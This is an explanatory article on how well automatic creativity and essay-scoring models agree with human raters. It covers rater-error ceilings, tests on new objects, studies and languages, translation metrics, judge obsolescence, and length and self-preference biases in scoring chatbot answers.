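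Ocsai 1.5's results show that agreement can be low even on an in-domain test. On the alternate uses task, its correlation with human ratings was 0.75 in German and 0.74 in English, but 0.54 in Chinese and 0.27 in Arabic. On its other English tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.56 for imagining the consequences of an unlikely event to 0.92 for naming instances of a category.

Open Creativity Scoring offers the current version, Ocsai 2, in two forms. The "paper" version was trained only on the training share of the data, so that other researchers can repeat the published results. The version listed first was trained on all the available data. This is sensible for users, since more data usually helps, but it leaves no held-out responses from those collections for testing the model people actually use. A researcher who tests it on a public dataset may be using its training data. The scoring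 page gives no correlation for either version.

### The ceiling that rater error sets

The human scores contain error, so we wouldn't expect any of these correlations to reach 1. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of a judgement that all raters share and a personal error unrelated to it, and each part has a variance of 1. A single rater's scores then have a variance of 2, half of it from shared judgement, so their reliability is 0.5. Averaging two raters' scores leaves the shared variance at 1 and halves the error variance to 0.5, so the reliability of the average is 1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

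Now imagine a model that predicts the shared judgement perfectly. Its predictions have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with the two raters' average, since the errors are unrelated to the judgement. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

r = 1 ÷ (√1 × √1.5) = 0.82

This is the square root of the average's reliability. A third human rater has the same covariance with the average but brings an error of their own, which raises the variance of their scores to 2:

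r = 1 ÷ (√2 × √1.5) = 0.58

The model beats the third rater by a wide margin, though the scores of both are based on the same judgement. A real model with a correlation of 0.71 would also beat that rater, but it would only match the average of three new raters, which has a reliability of 0.75 (√(0.75 × 0.67) = 0.71). In such a comparison, "better than a human rater" means less noisy than one person. It doesn't mean better than people at judging creativity, because the shared judgement includes every bias the raters have in common.

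For the German scientific ideas, the labels had a reliability of 0.742, which puts the ceiling at 0.86. Dividing 0.80 by 0.86 gives 0.93, an estimate of how closely the predictions would follow the raters' shared judgement if the labels had no error. By this measure, the model had little left to learn from these raters about this question.

The 2023 Ocsai paper described its ceiling differently. It found that human judges correlate with each other at 0.88 (quoted by Ashkinaze and colleagues) and took this as the approximate limit for a model. The actual limit is higher. If two single judges correlate at 0.88, each has a reliability of 0.88, and a perfect predictor of their shared judgement would correlate at √0.88 = 0.94 with either of them. Ocsai exceeded 0.88 for four objects. A correlation of 0.81 may be very good, but it leaves more room for improvement than the comparison with 0.88 suggests.

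Even the square root of the reliability isn't a strict limit on a model's accuracy in an in-domain test. When reliability is calculated from agreement between raters, one rater's consistent fondness for puns counts as error because the other raters don't share it. But a model trained on that rater's scores can learn the fondness and use it to predict the same rater's scores in the test set. This part of its accuracy would disappear with new raters.

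Ceilings also differ from study to study. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* brought together eight German studies of alternate uses. The reliability of their averaged ratings ran from 0.79 to 0.90, so the ceilings ran from 0.89 to 0.95. A correlation of 0.80 is a better result when the ceiling is 0.89 than when it is 0.95.

### Why whole people are easier to score than single responses

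Semantic distance agrees with raters much better on people's averages than on single responses, and the same is often true of rating models. Suppose three pupils each suggest two uses for a fork:

| Pupil | Raters' scores | Model's scores | Raters' average | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 and 5 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |

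The correlation is 0.63 across the six responses. Across the three pupils it is 1, although the model does not help identify any pupil's better idea.

Errors that vary from one response to the next largely cancel when a person's scores are averaged, and more so when the person gives more responses. Suppose ratings and predictions share only a component that reflects the person, with a variance of 1, and each also has its own unrelated variation between responses, with a variance of 3. For single responses, the correlation is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. For averages of six responses, the unrelated variance shrinks to 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, and the correlation rises to 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. This is how semantic distance can correlate weakly with ratings of single responses but fairly well once both are averaged for each person.

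Averaging does not remove an error that affects everything a person writes. If a model overrates a certain style and a pupil always writes in it, that pupil's average will be too high however many ideas the pupil gives.

A high correlation does not make a single score precise. At r = 0.8, if the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, they spread around a perfectly calibrated model's predictions with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. About a third of responses with a predicted score of 3 would have human scores below 2.4 or above 3.6. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviews the research up to June 2026 and treats a correlation of 0.70 as a provisional benchmark for automatic scoring. Some studies meet it for particular languages and tasks, but the review finds no support for using the scores to assess individuals.

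### What a correlation ignores

Suppose raters give four pupils' ideas scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. The correlation is 1, but a school that invites pupils with a score of at least 3 to a workshop would invite two using the raters' scores and three using the model's. The raters' average is 2.5 and the model's is 3.25, so a school that used raters in the autumn and the model in the spring would see the average rise by 0.75 even if the pupils handed in the same ideas.

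The average size of the error (0.75 here) or a plot of the two sets of scores would reveal the problem. When the distortion is this regular, a simple formula removes it, in this case doubling the model's score and subtracting 4, but finding the formula takes some human ratings of the school's own material. Bunched scores are harder to repair. In the German comparison, 37.8% of Ocsai's scores for the original German responses were exactly 2.3, and no formula can recover the differences between responses that received the same score.

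A correlation also depends on how varied the test responses are. When the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, the errors of the model with r = 0.8 have a standard deviation of 0.6 and make up 36% of the variance. In a selected group of pupils whose ideas are more alike, the human scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.75. If the errors stay the same size, they make up 0.36 ÷ 0.5625 = 64% of the variance, and the correlation drops to 0.6 even though the model is as accurate as before.

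### More of the same ratings

An in-domain result only supports using a model in place of the same raters on more of the same material. For example, a laboratory with 20,000 responses to one question could have people rate half of them, train a model on most of those ratings and test it on the rest. If the correlation is near its ceiling and the model's scores are on the right scale, the model can score the other 10,000 responses about as well as it scored the test set.

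On Patterson and colleagues' platform, people who design a test can choose from 15 objects for the Alternate Uses Task but can't add their own, partly so that the scoring models will work as intended.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried to stay close to the training data. In their experiment, more than 800 people from over 40 countries suggested one use for each of up to five objects. Before each suggestion they read example ideas, some from ChatGPT. The researchers scored the ideas with the original Ocsai and used only the five objects for which it agreed best with human raters (0.88 to 0.91). They describe the task as highly in-domain, which is true of the objects and the instructions to find creative uses. But the participants differed from those in the training data. The researchers recruited them through Reddit, Facebook advertisements and a newsletter for creative professionals, and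 many had read ChatGPT's ideas before writing their own.

The experiment found that seeing many AI ideas made people's ideas more varied as a group but no more original individually. Random errors in Ocsai's scores would make a small gain in originality harder to detect. It would be worse if Ocsai systematically underrated ideas that people develop from a chatbot's suggestions, because that could hide a real gain. Its high correlations with human ratings on older responses can't rule this out.

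## What happens on new items, new studies and newer models

Suppose a psychologist asks teenagers for uses for a towel and scores their answers with a model trained mostly on adults' uses for bricks and paperclips. The object is new, the respondents are younger, and the people who would otherwise have rated the answers did not rate any of the training data. An out-of-domain test measures how closely the model's scores agree with human ratings on material like this.

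### What can change between training and use

| What changes | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A towel instead of a brick | Ratings memorised for familiar answers no longer help, and scores for the whole object may be too high or too low |
| Raters and instructions | Raters who look for cleverness instead of rarity | The model predicts the old raters' tastes and strictness |
| Language or age group | Answers from ten-year-olds | The vectors may represent the text poorly, and an idea that is rare among adults may be common among children |
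| Scoring format | Picking the better of two responses | The model may fail to give a usable judgement |
| Generation of text-writing models | Answers from a newer chatbot | The flaws that used to mark a poor answer may be gone |

Unlike the other changes, a change of raters can alter the right score without altering the text. If one laboratory gives "paperweight" a 1 and another gives it a 2, a model that sees only the object and the response must be wrong for at least one laboratory.

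### Eight German studies

*Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* reports one of the few large tests on studies outside the training data. Janika Saretzki and colleagues pooled 49,391 responses from 2,320 people, who had suggested uses for 15 objects in eight studies by five research groups. The studies differed in participants' ages, time limits and the wording of instructions. At least two trained raters had scored each response. In late 2024, the researchers scored all the responses again with Ocsai 1.6, CLAUS and a prompted GPT-4.

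They then fitted a line to predict the human score from the automatic one, letting its intercept and slope vary by study and by object. They had first divided both sets of scores by their standard deviations, so the slope can be read as a correlation.

| Scorer | Average r | Prediction interval | Lowest and highest study | Lowest and highest object within a study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocsai 1.6 | 0.66 | 0.48 to 0.84 | 0.52 and 0.79 | 0.43 and 0.91 |
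| GPT-4, prompted | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.79 | 0.34 and 0.70 | 0.20 and 0.84 |
| CLAUS | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.55 | 0.36 and 0.51 | 0.26 and 0.66 |

GPT-4 had no training on creativity ratings but beat CLAUS, which was trained on more than 100,000 of them. CLAUS is built on a much older and smaller language model, so this doesn't mean that the ratings were useless. Ocsai 1.6, a fine-tuned version of a recent GPT model, did best.

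The prediction interval shows where the correlation in a new study of the same kind is likely to fall. Ocsai's average is fairly certain: its standard error is 0.04, which puts the true average between about 0.58 and 0.74. But the correlation also varies from study to study, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the interval reflects that variation:

0.66 ± 1.96 × 0.09 = 0.48 to 0.84

Ocsai's scores would account for 71% of the variance in the human ratings at the top of this range and 23% at the bottom. Collecting more responses in each of the eight studies would make the average more certain without making the studies more alike.

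The analysis fits a separate line for each object, so it does not penalise a scorer for rating all the uses for one object too low, as Ocsai did for bricks and knives. Suppose half of a study's responses are about bricks, and Ocsai's scores for these are one standard deviation too low. The correlation within each object is 0.66, but pooling the two objects without a correction lowers it to 0.66 ÷ √1.25 = 0.59, because the low brick scores add 0.25 to the variance of Ocsai's scores.

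Unfamiliar language alone can't explain why CLAUS did worst. Its training data included German responses, and its lowest held-out correlation in any language was 0.65. Translating the responses into English with DeepL raised its correlation only from 0.46 to 0.47. A student who checked 1,000 of the translations judged just 2.4% inappropriate. Even so, CLAUS's scores for the German responses and for their translations correlated at only 0.54, so its scores depended heavily on how an idea was worded. Translation lowered Ocsai's correlation with the raters to 0.60.

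Ocsai and GPT-4 both did worst on Study 7 and best on Study 6. They may share a weakness, since both are built on OpenAI models, and CLAUS, which isn't, had its best result on Study 7. Rater error can't explain the gap between the two studies, because both had six raters and almost the same reliability (0.81). Ocsai's fine-tuning can't fully explain it either, because GPT-4 had none. Saretzki and colleagues list the participants' ages and the test instructions among the possible causes of such differences, but didn't test them.

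An object that is easy to score in one study can be hard in another. The original Ocsai agreed with raters much better on tires than on bricks. In the German studies, Ocsai 1.6 did best on bricks in Study 6 (0.91) and worst on car tires in Study 7 (0.43). When the researchers scored English translations of the same car tire uses, Ocsai's correlation was 0.18, the lowest for any scorer and object.

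Clustered scores probably lowered the agreement too. Many of Ocsai's scores for the German responses were 2.3, and 94.2% of its scores for the translations were exactly 1, 2 or 3. GPT-4 could have used any number from 10 to 50, but it mostly used six values, including 15, 20 and 30. The test took place before Ocsai offered weighted scoring, which might have spread its scores out.

For the five studies with at least three raters, the researchers treated each scorer as one more rater and measured how closely its scores followed the panel's overall judgement. The average correlation was 0.80 for Ocsai, 0.74 for both GPT-4 and the human raters, and 0.66 for CLAUS. Ocsai was the best rater in two studies and the weakest in one, while CLAUS was the weakest in four. The researchers conclude that such a model could replace a single rater, though not necessarily a whole panel.

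### Stories in other languages and uses for other objects

Story scoring has held up better across languages. Luchini, Moosa and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assessment of Creativity in Multilingual Narratives*, trained models to rate the originality of short stories in 11 languages. One model, trained on English stories and on stories translated into English from the other languages, reached a correlation with human ratings of 0.81 on the English stories and at least 0.73 on the translated ones. Because its training included translated stories, the second figure doesn't show how well a model trained only on English ratings would score stories from other languages. Another model, which scored the stories in their original languages, reached at least 0.72 in every language. Originality may be easier to predict for stories because they contain far more text than a three-word use for a brick.

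Sun, Gu and colleagues ran an early test of transfer to new objects in the Alternate Uses Task in 2023 (*A New Dataset and Method for Creativity Assessment*). They collected uses for a bowl and a paperclip from about 1,300 people and fine-tuned BERT, a small open model, to sort the responses into creative and uncreative. A response counted as creative if at least one rater found some originality in it.

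On uses for a bowl, a model trained on bowls sorted 79% of the responses correctly, and a model trained only on paperclips sorted 73%. Calling every response uncreative would have been right 70% of the time. Training on the other object therefore cut the model's advantage over calling everything uncreative from 9 percentage points to 3. On uses for a paperclip, a model trained on both objects (67%) did slightly better than one trained on paperclips alone (65%), so some of what the models learned applied to both.

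The researchers also tested their models on another laboratory's data on uses for a box and a rope. The models classified 61% to 72% of responses correctly as creative or uncreative, compared with 58% for the box and 51% for the rope when every response got the more common label. The models transferred well to new objects and new raters, but the test left out borderline cases because the researchers counted only responses with an average rating of 1 as uncreative and those with 2 or more as creative.

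### New essay questions and new criteria

Examiners mark essays on many different questions by the same criteria, so researchers can test a model on new questions without changing the standard. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) took a version of Google's open model Gemma 3 that had been fine-tuned on 480 essays answering two questions, and tested it on 12,100 essays answering eight others. The test essays came from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and examiners had sorted them into low, medium and high bands. The model put 78% of them in the same band as the examiners.

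Essay researchers usually report quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With three bands, an essay that is one band out counts as 1 error point and an essay that is two bands out counts as 4. The model's errors came to 2,693 points. Random assignment of the essays, with the same number in each band, would give about 9,048 points:

kappa = 1 − 2,693 ÷ 9,048 = 0.70

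Kappa ranged only from 0.68 to 0.73 across the separate questions, and it was no higher for those that resembled the training questions. A version of the same scorer had reached 0.83 on held-out essays from the training questions. That test used half-point scores instead of bands, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.70 doesn't measure how much the new questions lowered agreement.

The writers' first language made more difference than the essay question. Among essays that examiners had put in the same band, the model gave higher scores to German speakers and lower scores to Japanese and Korean speakers. Of the essays that examiners had put in the low band, the model put 52% of those by speakers of European languages in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. The number of training essays from each group doesn't explain this. Korean speakers had written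 56 of the training essays and Spanish speakers 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers too low and Spanish speakers slightly too high.

Gayed points out that the bands are wide, so the German speakers' essays may have been better than others in their band. The same pattern would appear if the model penalised errors typical of certain first languages more than examiners do. In either case, the overall kappa does not show the difference between groups.

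The scoring criteria can also change. In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) used 500 school essays with human scores on six aspects of critical thinking. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on some aspects and tested it on other aspects and other essays, with each new aspect defined in the prompt. They report macro F1, which measures correct classification from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common score levels equally.

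The fine-tuned model reached 0.353, compared with 0.222 for the same model without fine-tuning, so training on the old criteria helped with new ones. But OpenAI's GPT-5, which was given the definitions but not trained on these ratings, reached 0.450. If a school often changes its criteria, a strong model prompted with the new definitions may serve it better than a small model fine-tuned on the old ones.

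Early fine-tuned judges could also fail when the scoring format changed. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four of them, including Prometheus, which was trained to grade one answer at a time. When it had to choose between two answers, it agreed with the reference verdict only 25% of the time on one test. When it graded the two answers separately and the researchers compared the grades, agreement rose to 54%. JudgeLM, which was trained on pairs like these, reached 82%.

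These results are now mostly of historical interest. The judges were built on small models from 2023, and three of the four were trained on labels written by GPT models instead of people. It's still sensible to use a rating model in the format it was trained on.

### Translation metrics outside familiar kinds of text

Machine translation researchers call their scorers metrics, and many of these are rating models trained largely on data from WMT, a yearly competition between translation systems that often uses the same kinds of text, such as news. The competition's organisers had described trained metrics as robust to different domains. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, using about 25,000 new ratings of translated biomedical abstracts.

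The trained metrics' lead over simple formulas was much smaller on biomedical text than on WMT text, although COMET, a widely used trained metric, was still the best on biomedical text. The formulas count the words or letters that a translation shares with a human one, so they don't depend on training data. The researchers used them as a baseline because good and bad translations may be easier to tell apart in one field than in another, so directly comparing a metric's agreement with raters on news and on biomedical text would be misleading.

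The ratings seem to be the source of the problem. When the researchers trained the underlying language model on more biomedical text, an untrained metric built on it improved, but COMET did not. Adding biomedical ratings to COMET's training data did help. Its Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 of these ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000. Ignoring ties, the 6,000 ratings raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from about 64% to 66%.

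Newer results are mixed. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports that COMET and another trained metric, MetricX, agreed with people better than word-counting formulas did, although neither had been fine-tuned on Esperanto.

The organisers of the 2025 WMT competition chose harder texts, and large language models produced many of the translations. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that three metrics not trained on ratings beat the trained ones at scoring single passages. They call this surprising and say it needs more analysis. In an interview with Slator, a translation industry news site, Lavie attributed the poor results of metrics such as COMET to biases learned from older training data.

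Informal writing may be another weak spot. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compared a COMET metric with a prompted judge. The two disagreed on 21% to 50% of conversations and social media texts, but on only about 10% of formal texts. Disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong, but the researchers also saw the metric give lower scores to translations that were better and more informal.

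*Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) adds that a metric's scores in a new domain may reflect how familiar the domain is rather than translation quality, and that human raters who overlook errors can hide this problem. One possible remedy is to give the metric examples along with the translation it scores. *COMET-poly* (2025) describes a version that receives other translations and their human scores, which might let it adapt to a new domain without retraining.

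### Judges of newer models' answers

Chatbot companies replace their models often, so a judge trained on one generation's answers soon has to assess the next generation's. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish changes in the question distribution (the subject and difficulty of the questions) from changes in the response distribution (the skill, style and quirks of the answers). In each case, the judge sees one question and two answers.

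The main test used competition-style mathematics problems. Weaker, mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of them on a single try, and stronger, mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%. The researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model and asked the judge to pick the right one. The judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

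For a judge trained on the weaker models' answers, the researchers define

future-proofing = accuracy on strong models' answers − accuracy on weak models' answers

A negative result means that the judge does worse on newer answers. They fine-tuned three open models as judges, each with three training methods, and all nine results were negative, from −0.9 to −6.2 percentage points. The largest fall was for Mistral-24B, the biggest of the three:

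| Mistral-24B as judge | Weak models' answers | Strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on weak models' answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Trained on strong models' answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Outdated training explains only part of this. Even before fine-tuning, the three judges scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong models' answers, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. The gain from retraining is better evidence that training data go out of date, because it compares two judges on the same answers. Here the gain was 5.9 points (71.1 − 65.2), and across the nine combinations it ranged from 0.3 to 7.6. On the weak models' answers, the retrained Mistral judge was 2.9 points worse than the old one.

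Training the old judge further on newer answers takes less compute than full retraining. Tested with one of the three training methods, it recovered about half of the benefit of full retraining for one judge, a sixth for another and nothing for the third. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that depend more on knowledge, the judges lost at most 1.8 points on newer answers, about as much as they had lost without fine-tuning.

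Fine-tuned judges can do worse on new questions than on answers from new models. The Mistral judge trained on strong models' answers scored 81.3% on new answers to its training questions, but 71.1% on questions it had not seen. Without fine-tuning, it scored about 38% on both sets, so the new questions were no harder. The judge had probably learned the solutions to some of its training problems, much as a creativity scorer learns the usual rating for an answer such as "doorstop".

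The labels in this study record whether an answer is correct. The right answer to a mathematics problem doesn't change, but creativity ratings can, because a new panel of raters may judge the same story differently or an idea may become stale. The study shows that a judge can lose accuracy even when the standard stays fixed, but we can't use its percentages to estimate how quickly a creativity scorer goes out of date.

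### Leaving out whole groups

A random split can't reveal any of these losses, because it puts responses from every object, study and kind of author in both the training and test sets. A better test leaves a whole group out of training. With eight studies, for example, developers can train on seven, test on the eighth, and repeat until each study has been left out once. They can do the same with objects, and with author types such as children and adults, speakers of different first languages, or people and chatbots. They should also choose the training settings without using data from the group being tested.

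If the model will have to score new objects in new studies, it should be tested on objects and studies that were both left out of its training data. When Kumar and colleagues added the test essays to the training data, with human scores on the old criteria only, macro F1 on the new criteria rose from 0.353 to 0.431. A test that left out only the criteria would therefore have overstated how well the model scores new essays on new criteria.

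Developers should report the result for every group, as well as the average and the spread. Suppose a model reaches correlations of 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.72 and 0.78 on five left-out studies. The average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.089. A rough 95% range for the next study is

0.67 ± 2.78 × 0.089 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.40 to 0.94

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five studies give only a rough estimate of how much studies vary. With 20 studies and the same average and standard deviation, the range would be 0.48 to 0.86.

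Two further figures help explain a poor result. The average error in each group shows whether the model's scores are too high or too low overall. The agreement between human ratings and a method not trained on them, such as semantic distance or a prompted judge, shows whether the group is hard to score in general.

Before relying on any of these figures, a laboratory can have people rate a random sample of its own responses. If the correlation in the sample is 0.66, the margin of error is about 1.96 × (1 − 0.66²) ÷ √n, where n is the number of responses, each from a different person. With 200 responses the margin is 0.08, so the correlation across all the laboratory's responses is probably between 0.58 and 0.74. The range predicted from other studies is much wider, from 0.48 to 0.84.

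## How length and machine-written text distort the scores

When researchers asked for unusual uses for a shoe, a chatbot suggested a portable Zen garden, then described its sand, pebbles and toothpick rake. A student under a time limit might have said only "a tiny garden". The extra detail doesn't make the idea more original, but a rating model may score the longer answer higher if longer answers tended to get higher ratings in its training data.

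### Why a model gives credit for detail

The length of a person's answer is a useful clue to its rating. "Doorstop", a common use for a brick, takes one word, while the student who thought of the ant bridge needed a whole sentence to explain it. If unusual ideas generally take more words, length helps to predict the ratings even when raters ignore it.

Suppose the merit of students' ideas, as their raters see it, has a standard deviation of 1. A model estimates that merit from the idea itself, with an unrelated error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Length, measured in standard deviations from the students' average, has a correlation of 0.5 with merit. The combination with the smallest squared error is then

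predicted merit = 0.43 × estimate from the idea + 0.29 × length

The estimate alone correlates with merit at 0.71, and adding length raises this to 0.76. A test on held-out student responses would therefore correctly show that using length makes the scores more accurate for those students.

If a chatbot's ideas are as good as the students' on average but its responses are two standard deviations longer, length alone raises its average predicted merit by 2 × 0.29, or about 0.6 standard deviations. A correlation calculated only on the chatbot's responses would not reveal this shift.

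The weight on length depends on how well the model can judge the idea itself. The best weight would be zero with a perfect estimate of merit and 0.5 with a useless one. Better models may therefore rely less on length, but any feature that correlates with high ratings in the training data and is more common among the new authors, such as polished phrasing, can distort scores in the same way.

Raters may also like detail for its own sake, and a model that favours it as much as they do is imitating them correctly. Scores are distorted when a model favours long answers more than people do. Min Tang and colleagues call this elaboration bias and found signs of it in a 2025 experiment.

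### Eighty-one students and ChatGPT-4o

In March 2025, for the Italian study of forks and shoes, Domanti and colleagues opened 81 chats with ChatGPT-4o, one for each student, and gave it the same instructions as the students. It produced 3,548 of the 4,813 responses, an average of 43.8 per chat compared with 15.6 per student. The students spoke their ideas aloud under a three-minute limit, which left little time for detail.

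The researchers then split the students into a more creative half and a less creative half by average originality score. Human raters scored the more creative students highest, followed by ChatGPT and then the less creative students. Ocsai, CLAUS and a prompted ChatGPT-4o all scored ChatGPT highest.

To test whether detail was the reason, the researchers cut every response down to its core idea and ran the three automatic scorers again. This time all three gave the more creative students the highest scores. The table gives the average scores, with those from CLAUS and the prompted ChatGPT-4o converted to the raters' scale of 1 to 5.

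| Scorer | Text scored | More creative students | Less creative students | ChatGPT-4o's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Full response | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| Ocsai 1.6 | Full response | 2.70 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Ocsai 1.6 | Core idea | 2.80 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| CLAUS | Full response | 3.09 | 2.96 | 3.31 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| ChatGPT-4o, prompted | Full response | 3.07 | 2.37 | 3.49 |
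| ChatGPT-4o, prompted | Core idea | 2.78 | 2.04 | 2.06 |

Ocsai's new ranking is the least certain. After statistical adjustment, the more creative students led ChatGPT by only about 0.04, and the difference was not quite significant by the usual standard.

The split also makes the students look better than they would as a single group, because dividing any group by its scores produces a higher-scoring half. ChatGPT's 81 chats would have had one too if they had been split. The researchers also split the students separately for each scorer, using that scorer's own averages, so the "more creative" group under Ocsai's scores may not contain the same students as the one under the raters' scores.

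A rough way around this is to compare ChatGPT with the average of the two halves of the students. On full responses, the human raters scored ChatGPT about 0.05 below the students, while Ocsai scored it 0.21 above them, CLAUS 0.29 above and the prompted ChatGPT-4o 0.77 above. On core ideas, CLAUS's gap disappeared and the prompted ChatGPT-4o scored its own ideas 0.35 below the students', but Ocsai still scored ChatGPT 0.14 above. Trimming responses to their core ideas therefore removed only about a third of the advantage Ocsai gave ChatGPT, and the new order in the table comes mainly from a wider gap between the two halves of the students.

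Ocsai's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.28 across all the responses, but at 0.59 across the students' responses. Longer machine-written answers may be part of the reason, but the human ratings also varied too little for a high correlation, since about 94% of them were exactly 2. Only 6 of ChatGPT's responses scored 4 or more, compared with 13 of the students', although ChatGPT gave almost three times as many responses.

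### Length or a preference for machine writing

Domanti and colleagues interpret the preference for ChatGPT's full responses as self-preference bias, a tendency of language models to favour text like their own. This explanation best fits the prompted ChatGPT-4o, which was scoring its own answers. It could also apply to Ocsai 1.6, which is built on the related GPT-4o-mini. But CLAUS also preferred ChatGPT's full responses, by more than Ocsai did, and self-preference explains that poorly because CLAUS is built on XLM-RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words, not to write answers.

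The trimming test also suggests that ChatGPT-4o favoured detail rather than its own ideas. Its average score for its own responses fell by 1.43 points when they were cut down to their core ideas. If it had favoured the ideas themselves, they should have kept more of their advantage. However, trimming removes phrasing as well as length, so a preference for ChatGPT's style could also explain the fall. In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* (op ‘t Hof, Hu and colleagues, 2025), AI assessors rated AI-written stories as more appropriate but not as more original, which doesn't settle the question either.

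A more serious gap in the Italian study is that the raters never scored the core ideas. Their ranking might also have changed, since the clever part of an idea can be in the explanation, and "portable Zen garden" may puzzle someone who hasn't read about the sand and the rake. The researchers suggest that future work test whether elaboration influences people too. One way would be to give people and models short and long versions of the same ideas and compare how much the extra words raise each set of scores.

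Tang's experiment provides clearer evidence that an automatic scorer can disagree with people. Dolan (2025) reports in *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* that 202 university students in Germany worked with another person, with Google or with ChatGPT. They suggested uses for pants and a fork, and imagined what would follow if there were no food. Trained judges rated the human pairs' ideas as the most original on all three tasks. The automatic scorer, Ocsai, rated the ideas from students working with ChatGPT above those of the human pairs.

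Tang and colleagues left the responses unedited and controlled statistically for the number of characters. Suppose ChatGPT-assisted responses score 0.30 points higher and are 60 characters longer, and every ten extra characters go with an extra 0.04 points. Length then accounts for 6 × 0.04 = 0.24 points of the lead, leaving 0.06. Domanti and colleagues write that this adjustment significantly reduced the lead of the ChatGPT-assisted ideas, while Dolan writes that the lead disappeared. On either account, length explains much of the lead. The method assumes that extra characters go with the same increase in score in both groups. It also removes some real differences in merit if better ideas need more words.

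A 2025 study by Vikram Arora and colleagues seems to contradict this. They devised the core-idea method that the Italian team later used, and applied it to answers from ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0. According to Domanti and colleagues, Ocsai still scored the chatbots' trimmed ideas as more original than the students'.

The results may be closer than they look. In the Italian data, too, Ocsai still scored ChatGPT's core ideas higher than the students' when the students are counted as one group. Length seems to explain only part of why Ocsai scores machine-written responses higher.

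Some of the lead that chatbots keep after trimming could be real. Chatbots can have good ideas as well as long answers, and the two are easy to confuse. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) found GPT-4's answers both more original and more elaborate than those of 151 people. Huang and colleagues note that language models outperformed people in some studies, while in others the top quarter of people outperformed the best model outputs. The chatbots in all these experiments are now old, and newer ones may have better ideas or write at a different length. Trimming can show that detail affected a score, but only human ratings of the same responses can show how much of a chatbot's lead people would agree with.

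### Stories and Reddit votes

For longer texts, researchers can reduce the influence of length before training. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) did this in *LitBench* with short stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. They paired stories that answered the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as the winner.

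Votes are a noisy measure of quality, so the researchers filtered the stories and the pairs:

- Each story needed at least 10 votes and 50 words, and could be no longer than 2,048 tokens.
- The two stories in a pair had to differ by at least 25% in votes.
- The winner had to be the later of the two, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer.

After these steps, the longer story won in 65.25% of pairs, so a program could have been right that often by always picking the longer story, without considering the writing. The researchers therefore sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often in each group. For example, if the longer story won 65 of 100 pairs that differed by about 200 words, they would keep only 35 of those 65 pairs and all 35 that the shorter story won. Always picking the longer story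 would then be right half the time.

This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. A reward model built on Llama 8B, a small open model, and trained with the Bradley-Terry method picked the winner in 78% of the test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the prompted judges, scored 73%, and small open models without this training scored about 56% to 66%. A trained generative judge also scored 78%, but training it to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

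To see whether the filters mattered, the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 1B, on less carefully selected pairs. With 395,000 pairs and no rule about which story came first, accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at about 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that followed this rule but had no length balancing, it levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly favoured the longer story in most cases. This larger set had more than twenty times as many pairs as the fully filtered one, but the extra pairs didn't make up for the missing filters. The model that reached 78% was larger, and the million pairs also lacked some of the other filters, so the gap between 70% and 78% isn't due to length alone.

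Balancing removes pairs in which the longer story won, so if readers preferred those stories for their better plots, it also removes some evidence about plots. Balancing also doesn't stop a model from learning other features that correlate with votes. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist, a punchline or wordplay. The votes come from Reddit users, whose taste in jokes may differ from that of other readers.

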